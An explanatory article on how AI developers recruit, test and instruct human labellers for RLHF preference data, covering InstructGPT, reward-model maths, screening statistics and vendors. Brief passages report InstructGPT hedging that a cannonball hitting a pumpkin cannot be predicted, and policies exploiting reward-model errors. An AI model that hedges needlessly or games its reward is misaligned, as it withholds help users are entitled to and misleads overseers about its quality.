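# Human labellers for preference data: recruitment, instructions and quality control

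## What labellers produce and what it is used for

AI developers pay human labellers to write example answers for language models and to judge the answers that models produce. Developers train models on these answers and judgements, so the labellers' work affects how a chatbot replies to everyone who uses it. Labellers are also called annotators, raters, contractors or AI trainers. Many work through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, which recruit and manage them for developers.

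Developers need this work because a language model is first trained only to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text, but it often fails to do what the text asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, a model at this first stage, for a short story in French about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on labellers' work, wrote the story.

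The main part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and changes so as to earn more. Nobody can write a formula that rewards a good story, so RLHF uses people's judgements instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two 2011 papers on inferring a goal from people's preferences between behaviours. Researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games before OpenAI applied it to text in 2019.

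### One prompt through three steps

A prompt is the text that a user, or a labeller playing a user, gives to the model. One example from Ouyang and colleagues is "Write a story about a wise frog".

In the first step, a labeller writes the frog story as a demonstration, which is an answer for the model to imitate. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who supplied demonstrations for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Training on the story raises the probability that the model gives to each of its words, given the prompt and the words before it. One story changes the model little, but training on thousands of varied answers moves it from continuing requests to answering them.

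Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a system that infers its goal from demonstrations struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Labellers can also judge answers they could not write themselves, because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

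In the second step, the model writes several frog stories and a labeller ranks them. Each judgement that one output is better than another is a comparison, and a collection of comparisons is preference data. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine outputs at a time because one ranking contains many comparisons. Ranking four outputs gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The judgement is only relative, so the "chosen" story in a pair may still be poor.

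OpenAI then used the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the story the labeller preferred and r_l the score of the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so σ(r_w − r_l) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. If the preferred frog story scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1.5, the probability about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The correction would also be about four and a half times as strong, because it grows with the probability that the reward model gave to the story the labeller rejected.

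The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss as any other pair 1.5 apart. The researchers therefore shifted the whole scale afterwards so that labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. They also kept all the pairs from one ranking together during training. When they shuffled the pairs into one large set, the same story came up in several separate updates and the reward model overfitted, doing well on its training examples but worse on new ones.

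If 70 out of 100 labellers prefer the first story, the formula gives the lowest average loss when that story scores about 0.85 higher than the second, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. A mild preference that everybody shares can produce the same gap as a sharp split between two groups, so the two scores don't show which is the case. To save money, the InstructGPT project assigned most comparisons to only one labeller each, so its data rarely showed whether labellers were split.

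Labellers take no part in the third step. The model receives one of about 31,000 prompts, writes an answer, and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training on the score alone tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes and score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted from the score a penalty for moving away from the model produced in the first step. If the new model makes an answer ten times as probable as the old one did, the reward for that answer falls by a constant times log 10. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with fresh comparisons. Some skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, most often with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

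Labellers also judged the finished models. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labellers who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences. But when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that labellers had rewarded hedging as a result and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

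### Human labels in 2026

According to Lambert's lecture slides, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, human data was the only way to get good answers and reliable feedback when OpenAI did this work. That changed once models reached about GPT-4's ability, because developers could then have a model write or judge answers more cheaply and much faster than people could. By 2026 human comparisons were one of several sources of training signal.

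The closest substitute for human labelling is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives Constitutional AI as a prominent case, in which the model judges by written principles that people chose. For mathematics and code, developers often need no judge, since a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. Such checks can also yield preference data. Lambert describes prompting a model for a poem in which every sentence begins with "g", prompting it again without that condition, and recording the first poem as the preferred answer to the first request.

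Most requests for frog stories have no correct answer to check, so developers have turned to rubrics, written lists of criteria against which a person or a model scores an answer. A rubric for a frog story might give two points if the frog's advice proves sound and take one away if the story stops to explain its moral. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatic check as the simplest rubric, with one criterion that an answer either meets or fails. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes training models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on rubrics written by experts. In this approach, experts apply their judgement when they write a rubric, which can then be used to score any number of answers.

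A rubric may not capture an expert's judgement. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess model-written work on 30 legal tasks, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes by choosing the better of two pieces. The researchers had prompted the model to write at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with that order and 0 means no relation, the comparisons averaged 0.908 and the rubric scores 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half the time. The gap was narrower for single judgements, where comparisons put the better piece first 67% of the time and rubrics 54%. This is a strong result for comparisons, but it covers one profession, one set of rubrics and quality differences that the researchers had made themselves. It also concerns assessment rather than training, and Yang and colleagues cite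 work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models.

People still do the older work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour) as tasks for paid workers. The models' training data also included text from other models. Outsiders don't know how much of the companies' preference data comes from people. Lambert reports no open model whose makers have released both their full human preference data and their methods for collecting it. People also now put much effort into writing prompts and setting tasks hard enough to test the best models.

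### Deciding what the labellers are for

Before hiring labellers, a project has to decide what role their judgements will play. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers have mostly left this unstated, and distinguishes three possibilities. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as members of a public with a right to a say.

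Suppose the frog prompt comes from an app for young children. One story is beautifully written but ends with a heron eating the frog. In the other, the frog lives but the writing is flat. Ten labellers consider which story the app should show, and six choose the one with the heron.

If the labellers' job is to apply the designers' judgement on their behalf, the correct choice is the story the company would choose. The company should hire people whose answers on trial items match its own and let go those whose answers differ too much. When labellers disagree, some of them have made an error, and the designers' answer determines which. If the designers would have chosen the gentle story, the six who chose the other one were wrong, and the designers may overrule them without further thought.

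Labellers can provide two kinds of evidence. If a project wants to know whether a sad ending distresses six-year-olds, it should hire people with relevant knowledge, such as child psychologists. If they disagree, some of them are mistaken, though the designers aren't especially qualified to say who. If the project wants to know what parents find acceptable, it needs a representative group of parents, and a six-to-four split among them is itself the finding. Keeping only the majority's answer, or dismissing the minority for disagreeing, would discard that finding.

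If the labellers have authority, their choice settles the matter because of who they are. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature": its members must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company must agree to be bound by their decisions. The four who chose the gentle story were outvoted, but they weren't necessarily mistaken. Coyne argues that labellers can have authority over the company that pays them, because governments set up independent agencies to supervise government, and a company could likewise avoid interfering once the process has begun.

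A company that claims to consult the public but removes labellers who disagree with its staff loses the independent views that were the reason for the consultation. It may also appear to have handed over responsibility that it has kept. Vague instructions cause problems too, because labellers told only to prefer harmless answers may follow company policy, their own conscience or a guess at public opinion, and the data will mix all three.

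Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension, citing the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". The classification is not clear-cut, because Ouyang and colleagues say in the same passage that they are aligning the model to their labellers' preferences, and they also mention the influence of the customers who supplied the prompts. They also screened applicants for their ability to recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive. Coyne counts this as a minor inconsistency because it treats labellers as sources of evidence.

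Coyne's main recommendation is that a project should split quality into separate dimensions instead of asking for one overall verdict, and give each dimension its own labellers, instructions, checks and way of combining answers. Tone can follow the designers' taste, because the product is theirs. Judging whether a stated medicine dose is correct requires evidence from people with the relevant knowledge, and judging whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about what the community thinks. Whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy is a question for people with the authority to decide it.

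The proposal costs more, and it leaves open how to combine the results. The heron story might win on style and lose on what parents will accept, and someone must decide how much each counts. Coyne replies that any single reward already weights such aspects, usually without saying how, and that designers, experts or the public can choose the weights. This is a fair reply to defenders of the single verdict, but it replaces the question of what the weights should be with the question of who should choose them. Coyne cites earlier work in which labels for separate aspects did better than one overall label, but reports no trial of the full scheme, so the case for it rests on argument and on a reading of how past projects were designed. Nobody appears to have published a response to the paper.

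## Recruiting, testing and training the pool

A project can hire individual labellers through a freelance site such as Upwork, pay a vendor to supply them, or contract with experts directly. It can also post small tasks on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where any registered worker who meets a few conditions may take them. AI companies mix these routes and also use recruiters to find academics and freelance professionals, according to Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025), a guide on a recruiting company's blog.

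OpenAI's early projects used both freelancers and people from vendors. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using labellers from Upwork and two vendors, Scale AI and Lionbridge. They trained the labellers themselves and built a website for the work, instead of using Mechanical Turk. Ouyang and colleagues later recruited the InstructGPT labellers through Upwork and Scale AI.

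### How many people to hire

The InstructGPT team kept its pool to about 40 labellers so that researchers could communicate more closely with a small group working full-time (Ouyang et al.). Researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, which would be hard to do for thousands of people.

A small pool also makes training worthwhile. The team collected rankings for about 51,000 prompts to train and check its reward models. Shared evenly among 40 people, that is nearly 1,300 rankings each, enough to justify a few hours of training per person. Crowd workers often do far less. In a Mechanical Turk experiment in Zhang, Mille and colleagues' *A Needle in a Haystack* (2023), 276 workers took an open set of tasks and completed about two each, too few for that much training to be worthwhile.

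The drawback of a small pool is that each person has a large influence on the data. If one of 40 labellers dislikes exclamation marks, this affects about 2.5% of the rankings. Forty labellers can be enough when they apply the designers' judgement, but measuring public opinion takes many more people, each of whom can do less. If 60% of all parents would accept the story in which the heron eats the frog, a random sample of 40 parents could easily give a figure anywhere between 45% and 75%, while a sample of 1,000 would usually give one between 57% and 63%.

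### InstructGPT's screening test

The InstructGPT prompts covered a much wider range than Reddit summaries, and some were controversial. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted labellers who would notice potentially harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They judged candidates on four criteria.

Candidates marked which of a set of prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings, for instance because they were sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers had marked the same texts and counted how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also ranked several model-generated answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Candidates then wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that needed a careful reply. The researchers scored each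 demonstration from 1 to 7 and averaged each candidate's scores. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

The team looked for at least 75% agreement on both flagging sensitive text and the rankings, and an average score of at least 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. These cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results. For example, they could still take a candidate who reached 80% on flagging and 6.2 on the demonstrations but only 73% on the rankings, if no other good candidate knew which words people in the Philippines find insulting.

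The team asked candidates about cultural groups because it wanted a pool that could collectively recognise many kinds of sensitive speech, and the law did not allow it to hire by demographic group. This question is the weakest of the four measures, since a confident candidate may claim more knowledge than a modest one who knows more.

The 75% cutoff for flagging is also hard to interpret because Ouyang and colleagues do not report what share of the test texts were sensitive. If a fifth were, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with the researchers 80% of the time and pass. A project that copies this test can avoid the problem by scoring the sensitive and harmless texts separately.

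### Qualifying crowd workers

Crowdsourcing sites offer many candidates, but a project knows very little about them. To find people on Mechanical Turk who could judge summaries of documents, Zhang and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Two hundred of these workers took a qualification task, which began by explaining six qualities of a good summary with good and bad examples. Workers restated the instructions in their own words and then judged three summaries on all six qualities. The researchers compared the answers with their own. They also added a highlighted instruction to the last document, telling workers to ignore the question and choose particular answers, to catch anyone who was not reading.

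Sixty-two workers failed that check, and only 26 of the 200 made at most one mistake. Those 26 qualified for about an hour of harder work, rating 40 summaries in ten batches, and 12 finished it. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12. A 99% approval rate was evidently a weak predictor of who could do this job.

Screened workers agreed with each other far more than unscreened workers did. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the level expected by chance. In a further set of 30 tasks comparing what different summaries covered, eight of the twelve screened workers finished within a week and reached an alpha of 0.534. The 276 workers who took the same tasks without the qualification process reached 0.080. Limiting this unscreened group to people who had spent long enough reading and had done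 at least three tasks made almost no difference. A statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of answers raised the group's alpha to 0.380, but kept only 19% of the workers. Stricter settings raised alpha further but left some tasks with no usable answers.

But workers who agree with each other can still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues compared the screened workers with experts on 50 questions, the correlation was only 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the test was too small to show whether the workers were good or bad. GPT-4, then new, reached 0.83 on the same questions, so the experts' answers were at least predictable. The researchers concluded that their process would need a further check on correctness.

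Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used a simpler procedure in *Trust or Escalate*, a study of when to trust a language model's judgement of chatbot answers. They needed human judgements for comparison, so they recruited people on Prolific, a site that supplies participants for research, and required fluent English, a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 99%. Candidates then took a test of ten comparisons that the researchers had written from their own guidelines. To pass, they had to score "more than 80%", which meant at least nine right answers. Twenty-one people qualified, and three to five of them judged each of 600 pairs of answers.

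### How long a test should be

Luck matters a good deal in a test of ten items. If a labeller gets any given item right with probability p, the probability of getting at least m right out of n is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k items the labeller gets right.

On a test of 20 comparisons with a pass mark of 16, a labeller who is right 85% of the time averages 17 correct answers and passes with probability 0.83. A labeller who is right 70% of the time averages 14, but still passes with probability 0.24. Someone who guesses passes with probability 0.006.

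| Items | Pass mark | Right 85% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.93 | 0.02 | under 0.000001 |

Even a short test keeps out nearly all guessers. Adding items mainly helps separate good labellers from mediocre ones. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 30 are right 85% of the time, 50 are right 70% of the time and 20 guess. About 37 people pass the 20-item test, including 12 from the 70% group. With 50 items, about 30 pass, including only four from that group. Raising the pass mark on a short test works less well than adding items. If candidates need nine out of ten, about 24 pass, but nearly a third of them are from the 70% group, and the project rejects almost half of the 85% group.

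Longer tests work better because a person's score varies less around their true ability. The typical variation is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the person's true accuracy and n is the number of items. For the labeller who is right 85% of the time, this is 8 percentage points on 20 items, 5 points on 50 and a little under 4 on 100. Halving the variation takes four times as many items. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish their workers' ratings from random noise until each worker had completed eight of the ten batches, or 32 ratings.

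A project can save money by testing in two stages. Zhang and colleagues gave the short task to all 200 people, then offered the long one only to the 26 who passed, budgeting $234 for it. Offering the long task to everyone would have cost about $1,800.

The formula assumes that every item is equally hard and has a right answer, which is often untrue of comparisons. The researchers in the Reddit project agreed with each other on only 73% of the comparisons they checked. At that rate, if one researcher had written the answers to a 20-item test, a colleague would have had about a one-in-three chance of scoring 16 or more. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons. A sensible test therefore uses items that several researchers have discussed and agreed on. These items will be clearer than much of the real work, though, so a high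 score does not guarantee good judgement on hard cases.

### Paid training

Candidates may do badly because nobody has shown them what the researchers want. OpenAI had this problem in an earlier project, published in 2019, in which labellers and researchers judged quality differently. The labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the resulting model did well by their standards but poorly by the researchers'.

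Stiennon and colleagues learned the task themselves before drafting instructions for a larger group of labellers. They compared many summaries, hired a few labellers to do the same, and talked through the disagreements.

Each new labeller began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. For example, a post might be from someone who is nervous about a first date at the beach and wants advice on what to bring. If a new labeller picks the summary that reads more smoothly, they learn at once that the researchers chose the other one because it mentioned the request for advice. They can then apply that reasoning to later posts.

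The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The paper doesn't give either threshold. Labellers were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing, but slow work cost the project more.

Afterwards, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons that both groups had judged. Researchers agreed with each other slightly less often, but the margins of error overlap. This suggests that the labellers had learned to apply the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did. It is unclear how much of this came from the initial training, because Stiennon and colleagues also gave labellers regular feedback throughout the project, dismissed the weakest, and changed how they collected comparisons.

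A project that tests people before training them may reject some who would have improved. Someone who starts at 65% agreement may reach 80% after an hour of feedback. Testing after training avoids this but costs more, because the project also trains people it will not keep. A cheap compromise, used on Mechanical Turk, is to have workers read the definitions and examples immediately before the test questions.

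### Screening for people who agree

An agreement score does not distinguish candidates who disagree with the researchers out of carelessness from those who disagree after careful thought. Screening on this score may therefore fill the pool with people who think like the researchers, and the high agreement that follows would partly reflect who was excluded.

Stiennon and colleagues more or less intended the Reddit project's labellers to extend the designers' judgement, which is the first of the roles that Coyne describes. They define the task as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and say they hired labellers because they had limited capacity to do the comparisons themselves.

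InstructGPT was meant for a much wider public, so the objection is stronger there. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their labellers do not represent the people the model will affect. They answer that they aimed to show that the method can align a model with a particular group, and do not claim to have picked the right one.

The InstructGPT researchers also offer evidence that their result does not depend on the particular labellers. Outside labellers, who came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training labellers did. In a second experiment, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

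This evidence answers only part of the objection. All five groups had passed the same screening, so the second experiment shows that screened labellers have similar preferences. The unscreened labellers are a better check, but they were choosing between InstructGPT and a model that often failed to do what the prompt asked. People with very different views could agree on which model was better and still disagree about a joke on religion or a question about abortion, where the choice of labellers matters most.

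Strict agreement cutoffs may gain little. In the Reddit project, Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding data from labellers who agreed with them less did not improve the reward model. These labellers had already passed the training stage, so the result does not justify dropping the entry test, but it does suggest setting the pass mark low enough to keep people who merely see some things differently.

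A project can also try to measure care separately from opinion. Zhang and colleagues' instruction to ignore the question catches people who are not reading, whatever their views. So do items with a factual answer, such as a pair in which one summary invents an event. On contested items, the project could ask candidates for a short reason and keep those who give a good reason for disagreeing. This takes more of the researchers' time, so it is easier to do with 40 people than with 4,000.

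### Vendors, AI interviews and specialists

By 2026 vendors were recruiting on a far larger scale. The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers for "You Could Be Next", published early that year by The Verge and New York Magazine and later in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026). Mercor said about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, and Scale AI claimed to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor counted more than five million experts in its network in November. If about 30,000 were still working each week, they made up less than 1% of that network.

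Candidates are easy to find, because many educated people are short of work. Dzieza reports that Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, had 16% fewer postings in August 2025 than a year before and 26% more applications for each. The site began connecting users to jobs producing AI training data. Others hear of the work from colleagues. One screenwriter found Mercor through a link another writer posted in a Facebook group for members of their union.

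Mercor began as a recruitment company matching engineers with technology firms. Its founders built an AI interviewer in 2023 because they could not keep up with the interviews by hand. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, describes it as a structured 20-minute video assessment. A worker whom Dzieza's article calls Katya turned on her webcam and talked to a male voice named Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later she received an offer that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

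An interview of this kind can establish that a person has the career they claim and can talk about it, but it tests labelling less directly than OpenAI's trial tasks did. A good lawyer may explain contract law well and still apply a rubric carelessly to the fortieth answer of the day. It is still unclear whether scores in AI interviews predict the quality of later work.

Training can be hurried too. The offer for Katya's second project said an introductory session on Zoom would start 45 minutes after she signed the contract, at half past six on a Sunday evening. Her first project had been cancelled after a few days, so she accepted. Workers on these projects usually don't know which company they are working for, because managers refer only to "the client". The InstructGPT labellers could ask the researchers what they wanted, but workers who don't know the client have to rely on the vendor's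 managers to pass their questions on. Contracts also forbid workers to describe their tasks except in general terms, so outsiders have little chance to compare how vendors select workers with how OpenAI did.

The kind of person vendors look for has also changed. The InstructGPT team wanted generalists with good judgement and told them to skip items outside their expertise. Dzieza found vendors advertising for chefs, archivists, private detectives, police sergeants and wildlife conservation scientists. One vendor wanted an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain the jokes in clear, logical language. Surge AI promotes its lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court and its musicians with platinum records.

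According to Dzieza, this shift happened because models trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but, outside programming, were still too unreliable to be very useful. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics for work in their own fields, such as financial analysis. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep growing as models improve. Foody runs Mercor, which sells that knowledge, so the prediction is also marketing, but the range of job advertisements fits it.

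Specialists are harder to test. A researcher at an AI company can decide which of two Reddit summaries is better, but usually can't say whether a wildlife biologist has chosen the right way to count otters. The project should therefore compare candidates' answers with those of a few specialists it already trusts, rather than with the researchers' answers. Agreement among the candidates is not enough, as the Mechanical Turk workers showed. The trusted specialists should answer the test items before seeing each other's answers. If they disagree on an item, it has no settled answer, and the project should not fail a candidate over it.

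## Telling labellers what counts as a good answer

Two capable labellers can disagree about an answer because one cares most about accuracy and the other about tone. A project settles such questions in an instruction document, which labellers read before they start and consult while they work. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for people setting up labelling projects, recommends a short paragraph on the project's purpose and how the developer will use the data, because labellers otherwise lack this context. The document also needs the steps of the task, the standards for good work, a style guide, answers to common questions, examples, and a rubric for grading what labellers produce. Mercor suggests that whoever writes the steps first do a couple of tasks and note each step along the way.

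The standards are harder to write. A labeller who knows only that answers should be accurate may be unsure how to rate one that contains no false statements but doesn't correct the user's mistake. In its sample rubric, Mercor classes failing to correct the mistake as a minor error and giving significant false information as a major one.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

OpenAI published part of the instructions that labellers used in the final evaluation of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues started from earlier research that called for models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They replaced honesty with truthfulness because judging honesty means comparing an answer with what the model believes, which they could not observe.

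The instructions defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It should use clear language, avoid rambling, and not assume that "the president" means the American one. It also shouldn't invent circumstances. For example, a model asked to reply politely to an email shouldn't write that the user is busy this weekend but free the next. It may, however, make up a context when asked for a letter to Socrates.

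A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary should contain only information from the original text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should point out that she didn't, rather than reply that the matter is unclear.

A harmless answer causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and doesn't damage property, the environment or the institutions people's wellbeing depends on. Abusive language and bad practical advice count as harmful. Sexual or violent content counts against an answer if the user didn't ask for it.

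Earlier in the project, labellers had also marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text. A stream of insults would do harm in a public chatbot but could help to train a filter that detects insults. The researchers instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an output was unsuitable for a customer assistant or denigrated a protected class (a group that the law protects from discrimination). Labellers could answer most of these from the text alone.

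The three criteria often conflict. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers that, for most tasks, being truthful and harmless mattered more than being helpful. They made an exception when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task concerned a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. One answer explains how to blot the stain, dab it with cold water and diluted vinegar, and test a hidden corner first, but falsely claims that this always works. The other warns that wine stains can be stubborn and suggests calling a professional cleaner. The labeller should prefer the first answer because it is much more helpful, its one false claim is minor, and the stakes are low.

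If the detailed answer recommended bleach, it would fail the test, because bleach dissolves wool and the definition of harm includes damage to property. If the user had asked about combining two medicines, the exception would not apply, and the labeller should choose the cautious answer even if the detailed one contained only a small error.

Labellers still have to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean. A labeller who has ruined a rug by trusting confident advice may not consider "always works" a small mistake. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This question works well for the rug example but is less useful for fiction, which few people request from a customer assistant. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text of some kind,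 including stories.

When two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, labellers were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user. If they couldn't tell which one that was, they marked a tie.

### Different priorities for training and evaluation

The published test applies only to the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. They reversed this order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

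They made this distinction because putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they hadn't decided which. Applications carry different risks, so a developer might want to set the limits separately for each. A model trained to refuse some requests might also turn down innocent ones.

Suppose a user wants a glowing review of a café they have never visited. A labeller producing training data would favour the most convincing review, while one doing the final evaluation would probably favour an answer that declined to write it. The reward model learned from the first kind of judgement. The finished InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could do harm, and when the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Putting the user's request first in training was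 reasonable for a research project that had postponed the question of refusals. But a developer who used the published instructions to collect training data would teach a different priority from OpenAI's.

### Detailed rules or personal preference

Instructions can be much shorter than OpenAI's. Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) adapts part of the InstructGPT guidelines for people comparing two chatbot answers on an eight-point slider. It defines the helpful answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Lambert lists only two reasons an answer may be unhelpful: the chatbot says it can do the task but doesn't do it, or it continues into an invented conversation between a human and an AI. Lambert also asks labellers to watch for incomplete answers, but gives no rules about truth or harm.

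Labellers can learn such instructions in a minute, and their choices reflect their own tastes, which is useful if the project is studying those tastes. But the developer can't tell why labellers chose as they did. One labeller may always pick the shorter answer and another the more thorough one, and both are following the instructions.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured how much detailed rules reduce this kind of disagreement. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had everyone judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. They measured agreement as a simple percentage and with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

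| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Asked the same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no useful difference. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their personal opinion, which suggests they relied on their own views. If a project defines "harmless" in one sentence, its organisers may therefore be collecting personal opinions without realising it.

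Röttger and colleagues think the use of rules should depend on what the data is for. Someone studying what people find hateful needs the disagreement between labellers, while a social media company that wants a model to apply its content policy needs rules. This matches Coyne's distinction between labellers who provide evidence and labellers who extend the designers' judgement. Röttger and colleagues consider it worst not to choose either approach, because the resulting data neither records people's views properly nor reflects one standard consistently.

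Rules also make quality control easier. If two labellers disagree, either one has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, and the project can find out which and fix it. Outsiders can read written rules and object to them. But nobody can foresee every case, and long documents take time to learn. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a leak that Röttger and colleagues cite. The people who write the rules may also overlook views they don't share, in which case high agreement shows only that everyone is applying the same mistaken rule.

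Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise a different problem with asking labellers which answer they personally prefer. They cite behavioural research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training. In two RLHF datasets, removing the labellers who gave the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, labels based on personal preference will sometimes record a passing reaction. Detailed rules would make the labels more consistent, but wouldn't reveal what people value either.

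### Judging each criterion separately

A project can also have labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that they don't have to trade one off against the other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had labellers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The labellers then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a full, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness than a refusal that mentions the legal risks, but lower for harmlessness.

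The researchers trained two models on these judgements. The reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score R. The cost model gives it a harm score C, which is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The aim of training is to

maximise the average of R, while keeping the average of C + d at or below 0

where d is a number the developers choose to set how strict the limit is. In practice, the language model learns to produce answers for which R − λC is high. The weight λ rises while the average harm is over the limit and falls once it is safely under.

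Suppose a detailed answer has R = 2 and C = 1, and a cautious one has R = 0.5 and C = −1. If λ is 0.2, the detailed answer scores higher, 1.8 to 0.7. If λ is 2, the cautious one scores higher, 2.5 to 0. They tie when λ is 0.75. A labeller who gives one overall verdict has to apply some such weight in their head. Other labellers may apply different weights, and the developer can't adjust these weights afterwards.

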